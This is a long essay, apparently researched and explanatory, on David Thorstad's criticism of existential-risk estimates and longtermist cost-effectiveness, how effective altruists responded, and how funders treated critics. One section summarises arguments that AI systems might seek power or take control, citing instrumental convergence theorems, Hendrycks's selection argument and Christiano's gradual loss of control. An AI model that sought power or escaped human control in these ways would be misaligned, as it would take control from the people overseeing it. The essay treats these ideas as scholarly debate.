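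These figures also depend on the low estimate of biological risk. If every century from this one on carried Ord's risks of 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 6 in total, the same program would save two billion years of life at about $125 each. That is close to the benchmark, even without assuming a time of perils. Work on one danger becomes more valuable as the estimate for that danger rises and less valuable as the estimates for the others rise.

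Ord saw no mistake here either. A typical species lasts a million years, and if humanity has even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus has, its average expected lifespan is more than a million years. He thought it more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. Another commenter asked why, and called this the central point of disagreement.

The third mistake is to neglect population dynamics by considering how many people there could be rather than how many there will be. MacAskill drew the future as rows of stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. If ten billion people at a time live on Earth for 500 million years, the future contains five million stick figures. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born,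 or two to three stick figures.

Thorstad thinks population matters even if people settle the galaxy. In a model by Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and prevention beats a reliable health program as long as the risk is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad assumed instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star, about five light-years away. For prevention to beat the health program, the risk then has to be below 0.145% per century.

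The projection of 20 to 30 billion is the weakest of Thorstad's numbers, because it extends a trend of a few generations over many centuries. He acknowledges the uncertainty but gives reasons to doubt that the trend will reverse. For example, birth rates are also falling in the groups that have the most children, and washing machines and disposable diapers didn't stop the decline. But his projections leave out digital minds, which are people or other conscious beings that run on computers. He notes that their populations might grow much faster than human ones.

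Ord said that all three are modeling assumptions rather than mistakes, and he is mostly right. The calculations Thorstad criticizes are valid if their assumptions hold. Thorstad has shown that changing the assumptions can change the results by factors of thousands, and that the original calculations came with little defense of those assumptions.

### What if nobody knows which model is right?

The best replies criticize the model itself. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall started with the *Stern Review*, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which he found plausible, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which he thought much too low. Assuming a constant rate makes sense only if people are sure the rate is constant.

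Rendall argues that they can't be. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, so the chance of it adds up over time. Superintelligent AI might endanger humanity only once, while the technology arrives. It might also be impossible to build, in which case the risk won't recur every century. Considering AI, space settlement and unforeseen developments together, he would give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Asked why, he said this was his subjective judgment, but he felt confident that 0.5% would be too low.

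A chance of that size greatly increases the value of prevention. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. A 10% reduction in this century's risk is then worth 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 160v, or about 16v, which is 160 times its value in the simple model. The scenario in which the risk falls would contribute less to this total than the other scenario only if its probability were below about 1 in 1,600. Thorstad would ask what evidence supports the 10% figure, as he does whenever someone defends a claim by giving it a small probability.

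Bentham's Bulldog (2025) made the same objection with different numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger supposed a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after averting one catastrophe. These assumptions make prevention 100 times less valuable than if survival were guaranteed. That reduction hardly matters to someone who began with an estimate of 10³⁰ or more future lives.

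A commenter, mhendric, thought this could be correct but pointed out that the argument began with dangerous technology and a large future population, and now also needs a technology that can remove nearly all risk. Many funders don't expect such a technology, especially if they doubt that superintelligence is coming. Another commenter, Arepo, questioned the reasoning about huge rewards, because in ordinary life larger promised rewards are often less likely to arrive.

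Rendall also disputes the assumption that nothing of value follows an existential catastrophe. Most disasters, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, who might have descendants for a very long time. This is a good reason to care about the distant future even if civilization is likely to collapse. It gives less support to the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable, because it also means fewer disasters would cause extinction.

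The remaining replies accept the model but dispute its inputs. Rendall cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought the *Stern Review* had exaggerated the yearly risk by a factor of at least ten. A lower yearly risk strengthens the case for prevention, but only by making the risk estimate less pessimistic. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the population projections by supposing a 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy lives, which reduces the expected value of prevention by another factor of 100.

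His more interesting reply is that a civilization lasting only 10,000 years could still achieve an enormous amount, for instance by creating vast numbers of happy digital minds. If the risk stays at 20% forever but every century after this one is worth a million times as much, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth about 80,000v, even without a time of perils. The growth in Thorstad's table is much too slow to cover this case. A commenter on his 2022 post had already suggested a sudden rise to a high plateau, and Thorstad acknowledged that he hadn't considered that kind of growth.

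## How did effective altruist researchers respond to the criticism?

Effective altruists gave Thorstad's criticism a lot of attention, but the organizations whose priorities it challenged don't appear to have published a direct reply. Most of the written answers came from individuals, often in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thorstad is fairly happy with the response. In a March 2026 post in his series *Getting it right*, he counted at least 115 forum posts that discuss his work. He wrote that very few groups do as much to promote criticism of their own views, and that he doesn't do half as much himself.

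A count of posts measures interest, though, and people can discuss a critic for years without changing anything. The responses took several forms:

| Response | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to review | Open Philanthropy | Asked Thorstad to review Carlsmith's report |
| Comments on a draft | Ord, the economist Philip Trammell and others | Commented on Thorstad's 2022 essay about the time of perils |
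| Prize | Judges of a 2022 criticism contest | Gave the essay an honorable mention |
| Talks | Organizers of effective altruist conferences | Hosted him in Oxford, in Cambridge and online |
| Summaries and copies | GPI and forum members | Summarized his papers and copied his blog posts to the forum |
| Written rebuttals | Ord, Byrnes, JWS, Chappell, Rendall, Bentham's Bulldog | Disputed his claims in comments and posts |
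| New models | Rethink Priorities, a research organization | Extended the model behind his argument about prevention |
| Changes to published work | Carlsmith | Conceded in 2024 that the classic argument for power-seeking needs very easy takeover |
| No direct reply found | MacAskill, 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy | – |

It's hard to say how much Thorstad contributed to Carlsmith's change, since Garfinkel had raised similar doubts in his review. Carlsmith published Thorstad's review, so readers could see how much the two disagreed. Open Philanthropy used to commission many academic reviews like this one. According to Thorstad, not all of them were enthusiastic, and the foundation didn't always act on them.

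Thorstad said in Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* that he also had to rewrite part of his discussion of population because audiences kept asking whether he was uncertain about the forecasts.

### A prize for the essay and one for its rebuttal

The forum's 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism drew 341 entries, and the judges split $120,000 among 31 of them. Thorstad's essay was one of 20 honorable mentions, worth $1,000 each. The judges liked its concrete model of the value of the future and how it showed what someone has to believe to reach certain conclusions. They disliked that it didn't engage with reasons for or against its assumptions.

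They thought the top comment under the essay had supplied those reasons so well that they gave it $1,000, the same amount the essay received, although nobody had entered it in the contest. It appears to be the comment by Mark Xu, who objected that the essay's argument depended mostly on the assumption of constant risk.

The judges' complaint was a little harsh, since the essay had examined two arguments for expecting the risk to fall. Thorstad took the comments seriously. He asked Xu to develop the objections into a model, and promised an acknowledgment in the published paper to anyone whose comment materially changed it. He also offered beer.

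In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for challenges to its own views on AI, with $225,000 in prizes, and Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions. The winning entries were more skeptical of AI risk than the foundation was. Someone from Open Philanthropy said on the forum that the entries hadn't collectively changed the judges' views very much, and that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their beliefs. One reader was upset that Open Philanthropy hadn't put this at the top of its announcement, because without it the foundation appeared to have become less worried about AI.

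Thorstad's arguments were easy to find, but his papers sometimes drew little discussion. The Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) *Summary* of *High risk, low reward* explains the paper's argument in plain language. A forum member wrote *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* as part of a sequence on GPI's papers, and the forum also has a copy of Thorstad's blog series on the same subject. The 2022 essay drew 67 comments on the forum, while a later post presenting the journal version drew three, including a complaint that GPI had put up four posts at once.

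### Did anyone build the missing models?

In December 2024, a supportive reader called mhendric complained in a comment on Thorstad's yearly update that the papers were "briefly acknowledged, then simply ignored". mhendric saw no sign that 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy had taken them up, even though *Ethics* had accepted the paper on moral mathematics. For non-philosophers, mhendric explained that *Ethics* is to moral philosophy roughly what *Science* or *Nature* is to the natural sciences.

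Thorstad had criticized the few explicit calculations of the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they left out background risk. The natural response would be to correct those calculations or publish better ones, and to compare the results with those for charities that distribute bednets or cash. mhendric hadn't seen any new calculations of this kind and asked readers to send some, but nobody in the thread did.

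At least one relevant model already existed. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* (2023) starts from the model by Ord and Adamczewski that Thorstad had used, and lets both the risk and the value of the future change over time in more complicated ways. Rethink Priorities later wrote that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can be worth a lot, but that its value can be much less than astronomical if the background risk is high or the future doesn't improve very fast. This largely agrees with Thorstad about how the argument works, but doesn't settle which assumptions are true.

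Alexandrie and Eden, economists at and around GPI, added another model in 2023. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* considers philanthropists who give equal weight to present and future generations. Alexandrie and Eden found that standard population models don't support giving extinction prevention unique priority, although such philanthropists are often told to put it first. In the comments on his 2022 essay, Thorstad had told Xu that he and his colleagues had just talked Eden into writing a chapter for a book on longtermism, because some of her models favor raising children or investing in economic growth now.

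Neither model estimates how much risk a particular grant removes or what that costs, which is the other half of mhendric's test. Rethink Priorities has also tried to estimate this. It began with a tool for comparing causes in 2023, and in May 2026 it launched a fund based on a newer model (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The newer model compares malaria nets, campaigns to help caged hens and grants for AI policy on one scale. For funds that work on AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity, it estimates the years of life saved by averting catastrophes in six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years away.

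This format can account for background risk, but dividing the future into periods doesn't do so automatically. If other dangers carry a 20% chance of extinction per century, humanity has only about a one in three chance of surviving five centuries, so a benefit that far away should count for about a third as much. The model's discount factors are separate from this correction because they represent how much someone cares about later benefits, not how likely those benefits are to arrive.

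mhendric's complaint was therefore too strong as a description of the whole movement, but it still seems right about the two organizations mhendric named. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published a calculation that defends its work on existential risk and allows for background risk. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the movement's effort to set priorities in 2025 went into comparisons across causes, so such calculations are scarce for every kind of cause, and Thorstad's critics may not have been avoiding him in particular.

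### Why wasn't there an official reply?

The question came up again five months later, when Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading organization or prominent longtermist had given an official or nearly official answer. Mathers saw little point in asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. Commenters suggested work by Carl Shulman, Tarsney and Rethink Priorities, but nobody named an official reply. JWS said the answer was "no" as far as major publications after Thorstad's were concerned.

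Trammell thought no reply had been needed because earlier work had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject. In his view, people who knew that work would skim a new paper, find nothing in it and move on, while newcomers would assume nobody had an answer.

His main example was *The Scope of Longtermism*, in which Thorstad argues that the best choice for the long-term future is the best choice overall in fewer situations than longtermists suppose. Thorstad's reasons are that most effects fade quickly, unpredictable good and bad effects tend to cancel out, and people often don't know which action would help the most. He allows an exception for the Spaceguard Survey, a program to find dangerous asteroids. Trammell replied that this exception is enough to make longtermism apply to every decision about where to give a dollar, because the donor can always choose asteroid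 monitoring. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that a dollar given to improve asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as a dollar given to the best global health charity does in the short term.

Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that longtermists mostly favor work on AI, which can't be defended with an argument about asteroids. Trammell replied that he was only claiming that Thorstad had failed to answer Greaves and MacAskill in his paper, which seems right. David T then pointed out that asteroid monitoring is worth much less if AI is likely to end humanity soon anyway. Thorstad makes this argument about background risk in a different paper. Trammell accepted it as a reasonable challenge but couldn't find it in *The Scope of Longtermism*. His asteroid example therefore works against that paper taken alone, but is a poor basis for dismissing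 all of Thorstad's papers.

Later in the thread, Trammell gave a more convincing explanation of the silence. He said that by the time Thorstad had made some new arguments and his arguments were widely known enough to deserve a reply, the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had mostly moved on, because AI was advancing faster than they had expected and they thought philosophy about AI was now more valuable. JWS put more weight on longtermism's poor reception among intellectuals in 2022 and the collapse that year of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement. According to JWS, only 3 of the forum's 20 top posts on longtermism were less than about three years old, a count that fits both explanations.

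Mathers also mentioned that work on AI safety might be worth its cost just for the people alive today. An organization that believes this has less need to answer Thorstad's arguments about the far future, though it would still have to defend its estimate of the risk. JWS wanted organizations that do rely on longtermism to say so and to publish their estimates of how long the time of perils will last and how much their work reduces the risk. This request is fair because outsiders can't otherwise tell which of Thorstad's arguments apply to each organization.

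Thorstad has left objections unanswered too. Trammell emailed him one in November about the time of perils and followed up in February. Thorstad replied only that he had been too busy to consider it.

### Journals and forum posts

Part of the problem is that Thorstad publishes his main work in academic papers, while many of the people who disagree with him write forum posts and reports. He discussed this with Jonas Hallgren, who works on AI safety, in the December 2024 thread.

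Hallgren agreed that the early papers on power-seeking weren't fully right but said Thorstad had ignored newer arguments. One was a 2023 paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who compares AI development to natural selection. He argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to ruthless systems may outcompete those that don't, so such systems could spread even if most possible goals gave an AI no reason to seek power. Hallgren also mentioned Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, in which people gradually lose control as they rely on systems that pursue easily measured targets.

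Thorstad answered that an academic paper has to treat one argument in depth, and that the evolutionary argument would need a separate paper. He said his choice of which arguments to criticize is "largely driven by" whether the people making them can get them into top journals and conferences. He took on the power-seeking theorem, for example, because it had appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He said academics distrust arguments that haven't met this standard and gain little in their careers from answering them. He thought the evolutionary arguments were still well short of that standard.

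This is a sensible way to avoid wasting time on bad arguments, but it means Thorstad's papers can miss people's actual reasons for worrying. Someone whose fear of AI comes from Hendrycks or Christiano can accept everything he says about the theorem and stay just as worried. His blog covers more, including criticism of Carlsmith's report, *The Precipice* and *AI 2027*, none of which came out in academic journals. The long version of his paper on power-seeking also discussed a formal argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because some effective altruists had found it persuasive. He thought it much weaker than the theorem by Turner and colleagues, and cut it from the version he submitted to a journal.

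Journals can also reject a criticism because its target is too weak. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* turned down Thorstad's paper on the theorems, complaining that the arguments it examined ranged from "silly napkin-math" to speculative metaphysics. The editor worried that even a critical paper could make those arguments look like legitimate science. Thorstad says this is the most common reason leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism. An argument can therefore influence large donors for years while academic journals publish neither the argument nor a reply to it. This gives someone in Thorstad's position a good reason not to choose which arguments to criticize based on what journals will publish.

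Researchers who write only on the forum are also less likely to be read or taken seriously by academic philosophers. Thorstad told Hallgren that philosophers usually treat forum posts as public outreach, and suspect that the research behind them hasn't been done or wouldn't hold up. When Hallgren asked about two of Ord's posts on the long-term future, Thorstad first said that he would like to see them written up as papers. Ord's objections to the "three mistakes" are among the best, but they are in comments under a copy of a blog post, so a philosopher who reads the paper in *Ethics* will probably never see them.

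Writing for academics even led Thorstad to make a bolder claim. In his draft of the paper on moral mathematics, he wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee thought this was too weak, so in the published paper he wrote instead that under many assumptions reducing existential risk would be less valuable than helping people in the near term.

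Forum discussion is faster than journal publication. Hallgren suggested defining power-seeking as minimizing free energy, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to reduce surprise. Thorstad replied that if nearly everything does this, power-seeking in this sense can't show that AI would take power away from people. Hallgren agreed the next day. The theorem by Turner and colleagues first appeared in 2019, and Thorstad's journal article about it came out in 2026.

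### The dispute over race science

Some readers questioned whether to trust Thorstad on existential risk because of a series he began in 2024 on "human biodiversity", a name for modern race science, and its influence in effective altruism and neighboring communities. One post discussed a well-known blogger and quoted an allegedly leaked private email. In the December 2024 thread, a reader called justsaying said that the post was unfair, relied almost entirely on the email, and undermined Thorstad's credibility elsewhere.

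Thorstad answered that the email was one of several sources and that he had labeled it as alleged. He had also asked the blogger whether it was authentic, and the blogger had declined to comment. Another reader, Jason, defended Thorstad on similar grounds. Mathers, who mostly agreed with Thorstad's conclusions about the blogger, objected to the idea that the post should affect how people read Thorstad's other work. Mathers argued that much of that work is philosophical argument that isn't very technical, so readers can judge it for themselves unless they think Thorstad is lying.

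Mathers is right about the papers on the value of prevention, because anyone can check their algebra. Trust matters more when Thorstad reports what experts think or what a long document contains, because few readers will look it up. In his posts on biology, he reported the superforecasters' change of mind but left out the specialists'. That omission is a much better reason to check his sources than a quarrel over race science.

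## What does it show that funded institutes employed their critics?

It shows that a researcher on a temporary contract could argue against high existential risk estimates, publicly and at length, at an institute that depended on donors who took those risks very seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how the money affected everyone else, because nobody has published a record of the critics who were rejected, gave up or never applied.

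### Who paid for GPI?

GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a pledge of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to GPI up to October 2023, totaling about $17.6 million.

Open Philanthropy wasn't GPI's only funder. Hilary Greaves, who directed GPI until 2022, reported in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2019* that it had so far received £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors (Greaves 2019). In *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020*, she reported another £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £0.6 million from others (Greaves 2020). By those figures, Open Philanthropy had provided about 58% of the money by the time Thorstad arrived.

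Much of the funding was for junior jobs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, the first grant would pay for three untenured early-career research fellows, along with support staff, visitors and a bigger office. The 2020 grant was for more such fellows. Open Philanthropy said that with the 2021 grant it wanted to help grow "the community of people doing research on humanity's long-run future". A donor with that aim doesn't need the researchers to agree with one another, but presumably hopes they will find the subject worthwhile.

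The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) prioritized projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce and that addressed the most crucial considerations for someone trying to do as much good as possible. A sound objection to longtermism would qualify, since a donor would want to know about it before spending large sums on the far future. In GPI's first full year, every researcher had at least one project centrally related to longtermism. Greaves's 2019 report summarized five of the resulting papers. In one, she and MacAskill defended longtermism. In another, her colleague Andreas Mogensen found strong grounds to reject a principle that Greaves and MacAskill might use to get from "this option is best" to "you ought to choose it". In a third, Tarsney examined whether anyone can predict effects on the far future well enough for them to matter. So GPI was already publishing objections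 to its director's main argument before it hired Thorstad.

### Thorstad's time at GPI and afterwards

Thorstad was one of four postdoctoral researchers who joined GPI around October 2020, nearly doubling its research team. GPI doesn't seem to have hired him as a critic of risk estimates. His first working paper there, written with Mogensen in 2020, was about how people can use simple rules to make decisions when they have no idea what the most important consequences will be. In 2024, Thorstad wrote that when he came to Oxford, people widely thought that consequentialism, totalism and fanaticism led almost inevitably to longtermism. His main aim in writing on the subject has been to show how someone who likes those views can remain unconvinced of longtermism.

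The Global Priorities Institute's final list of publications includes his papers on the value of prevention, the scope of longtermism and the singularity hypothesis. The institute kept its ties with him after he left. Its *Our team* page lists him as a senior research affiliate, and in 2024 it published his criticism of the power-seeking theorems as a working paper, with Vanderbilt as his affiliation. He, Greaves and Jacob Barrett edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume that includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism.

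In the paper on the theorems, Thorstad thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries a great deal about AI. The fund paid for this attack on one of the main arguments for existential risk, even though it is devoted largely to reducing that risk.

His departure looks like an ordinary academic career move. He left a temporary job for one that could lead to tenure. Barrett, another philosopher GPI hired in the same month, also became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt.

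The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing statement, and said that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of its work. Oxford had closed the Future of Humanity Institute the year before. In December 2024, Thorstad had said he hoped to write about how global priorities research, the field GPI was founded to promote, had a declining role in many parts of effective altruism. This fits Trammell's remark that the people who had worked on the case for longtermism had mostly moved on. The dates don't suggest that Thorstad's criticism caused the closure, since Open Philanthropy gave GPI another $3.1 million in October 2023, just after he left.

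### Two authors who met resistance

Other critics in the same funding network had a harder time. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose. A footnote in their paper lists the field's funding sources. Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute over $14 million, and Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's.

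They criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism and transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable for people to become something more than human). They pointed out that under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. They doubted that many people would agree, and wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction.

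Cremer and Kemp objected that the field's methods and definitions couldn't support its conclusions. They didn't argue that the risk is low, so the resistance they met can't have been a reaction to low estimates. Kemp has since complained that scientists neglect the worst climate scenarios, which is nearly the opposite of Thorstad's view.

In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. Some of the people who told them that the movement welcomed criticism then tried to stop them from publishing. These people, often senior scholars, were largely afraid of offending funders. They said privately that people who criticized central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp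 didn't know whether this fear was justified. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

Several funders replied in the thread. MacAskill said he was sorry to hear what had happened and offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism. A grantmaker named Nick promised not to hold such criticism against the two or their institutes when making funding decisions. Another commenter agreed, and added that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also wanted to pay for critiques.

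These replies are good evidence of what the funders intended, or at least of what they were willing to promise in public. They are weaker evidence about whether people at the institutes were afraid to publish criticism, because people can fear a punishment that nobody plans to impose. If the head of an institute thinks there is a 5% chance that a paper will lose it a $3 million grant, the expected loss is $150,000, which is probably more than the institute gains from any one paper. The head might then discourage the paper even if every funder would have welcomed it.

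Some readers thought the problem was the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi found it poorly argued and too broad, and said that people can rightly lose funding for bad criticism, though Rubi didn't think anyone should for this paper. Another reader objected that Cremer and Kemp had treated Bostrom's discussion of extreme surveillance as a proposal, when he was considering what might be necessary if a hypothesis he wasn't sure of were true. Cremer told Rubi that the paper was meant to list the field's open problems, which it couldn't have done by covering only one.

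The paper covers a great deal in little space, which could explain a lot of unfriendly reviews. It can't explain why reviewers would mention funders, if Cremer and Kemp reported those conversations accurately. But they didn't name the people who had tried to stop them, so readers have only one side. Guy Raveh, another commenter, pointed out that it is hard to separate a judgment about the quality of research from disagreement with its conclusions. That would be hard even if readers had both sides, because a reviewer who shared the assumptions under attack could sincerely mistake disagreement for a judgment about quality.

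### Four explanations

The other critics also had ties to the movement. Tarsney and Bales worked at GPI, where Bales became an assistant director. Gallow drafted his paper on instrumental convergence during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. Halstead's doubts about Ord's climate figure came from a study he did for a book by MacAskill, a leading longtermist.

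There are at least four ways to explain why so much of the criticism came from inside:

- The institutes were open to dissent. Critics should then be able to publish under an institute's name and keep their ties to it, and donors should go on paying.
- The institutes selected critics who shared most of their premises. The critics they employed should then mostly argue about facts and probabilities, while people who reject the ethics have a harder time.
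- Hosting critics made the institutes more credible but didn't change any decisions. There should then be plenty of praise for criticism, and grants that look the same as before.
- Jobs outside the network made the bluntest criticism possible. Critics should then be milder before they leave and harsher afterwards.

More than one of these could be true, and most of the evidence fits several of them.

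**Openness** to criticism explains Thorstad's career well. He gave Open Philanthropy a risk estimate about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's while it was paying for much of his institute. He then criticized the movement's case for prevention in a GPI working paper. Open Philanthropy awarded GPI another $5.6 million in 2023, when his blog was already running. That grant funded the whole institute, so it shows at most that the donor tolerated him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant is better evidence because it paid for a specific critical paper. Openness doesn't explain what happened to Cremer and Kemp well, unless their reviewers badly misjudged the funders.

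Shared premises would explain the difference between the two cases. Thorstad shares much of the movement's ethics and argues that donors have miscalculated, without challenging their values. Cremer and Kemp objected to building a whole field on total utilitarianism, which implies that they don't think donors should choose the values for everyone.

But GPI also published people who rejected its ethics. In May 2023, Thorstad recommended critical papers by Richard Pettigrew, Karri Heikkinen and Emma Curran from GPI's working paper series. Heikkinen and Curran questioned whether small benefits to enormous numbers of people can simply be added up. None of the three is on GPI's final list of staff and affiliates, so GPI may have been more selective about whom it employed than about what it published. It ran workshops and a summer program partly to find recruits, and aimed them at academics who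 might want to move into its field. People who think it is misguided to ask how to do the most good would rarely have applied.

That would be a kind of selection even if no donor or hiring committee asked about anyone's opinions. Thorstad described another kind. A philosopher gets much more credit for a paper about feminism or Marxism than for one about what either implies for effective altruism, so few outsiders will spend years learning enough about the movement to criticize it well. GPI paid people to spend those years, so it is not very surprising that a critic who knew the movement's models in detail once worked there. This is a reason to doubt that donors were choosing tame critics.

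**Credibility without influence** is the hardest of the four explanations to test. GPI's papers in journals such as *Ethics* made its subject more respectable, even when they attacked the case for working on it, and whether or not anyone had planned this. As this explanation predicts, neither Open Philanthropy nor 80,000 Hours appears to have answered Thorstad's arguments about the value of prevention. But a donor who read his papers carefully and found them unconvincing would also have gone on as before. Distinguishing the two would require seeing how grantmakers discussed the papers, and they have published little of their reasoning. For the 2020 grant to GPI, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount.

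### Did he get blunter after leaving?

If Thorstad needed a job elsewhere before he could speak freely, his posts should have changed when he left Oxford. His blog updates of May 2023 and December 2024, and his later post on *AI 2027*, show what he wrote about and when:

| Subject | While at GPI, from December 2022 | After he left in autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | Ord on climate change, Carlsmith on AI | Ord and MacAskill on biology, *AI 2027* |
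| Donors | Billionaires and democracy, their motives, the sources of their wealth | How much discretion donors should have |
| Conduct in the movement | Bostrom's email, *TIME* magazine's report on sexual misconduct | Race science |
| Work on existential risk | Weaknesses in the arguments for it | Its harms, such as surveillance and inequality |

The posts about donors and conduct matter most, because they could have caused him more trouble than a dispute about crop yields. By May 2023, he had published five posts on billionaire philanthropy, which his institute depended on. He had also written three about a 1990s email in which Bostrom, who directed another Oxford institute, used a racial slur, and about the movement's reaction. In June, he told a reader that he was not an effective altruist and needed to keep some distance from the movement.

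The later posts on race science are at least as harsh, but the change is small. He had drafted the post on donor discretion by May 2023 but didn't publish it until 2024. He was publishing equally sensitive posts at the time, and his new job left him less time to write. He had posted every week at GPI, but only every two weeks by the end of 2024. The delay is therefore weak evidence of caution.

Having a job lined up elsewhere may have made it easier for him to write about donors and scandals, but he doesn't seem to have needed one to dispute the probabilities. He announced in May 2023 that he was going to Vanderbilt. American philosophy departments usually make their offers in winter or early spring, so he may have known he was leaving when he wrote some of the posts about Bostrom and the billionaires. But his review for Open Philanthropy and his 2022 essay came earlier, when he presumably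 had no such offer, and though politely worded, they contained most of the substance of his criticism.

He moved to Vanderbilt, where his prospects still depend on what other people think of his work. Those people are now academic philosophers, who have their own views about which criticism is worth publishing.

### The critics nobody counted

Even a complete account of Thorstad's career couldn't show how institutes treated critics in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 critics and 200 other people apply to a group of institutes, which hire four of the critics and 40 of the others. Everyone has a 20% chance, so the hiring is fair. If 100 critics apply instead and the institutes hire the same number from each group, a critic's chance is only 4%, a fifth of anyone else's. In both cases, an outsider sees 44 researchers, four of whom are critics.

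Application records would distinguish these two cases, but they would miss people who never applied. One anonymous commenter in the thread about Cremer and Kemp's paper wrote that openly disagreeing with the status quo would probably end any chance of a job or grant from effective altruist organizations. Others had privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for a paper they wouldn't have dared to write themselves. The institutes lost these critics without rejecting anyone, whether or not the danger was real.

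The public cases aren't a random sample. Thorstad is well known partly because GPI gave him time to write his papers, and Cremer and Kemp partly because they described the pressure on them. A critic who was mildly discouraged and changed subject would appear in neither group. Researchers could still interview former staff and unsuccessful applicants, or compare the later careers of junior researchers who published criticism with those of colleagues who didn't. They would have to rely on old records and memories, because both Oxford institutes have closed.
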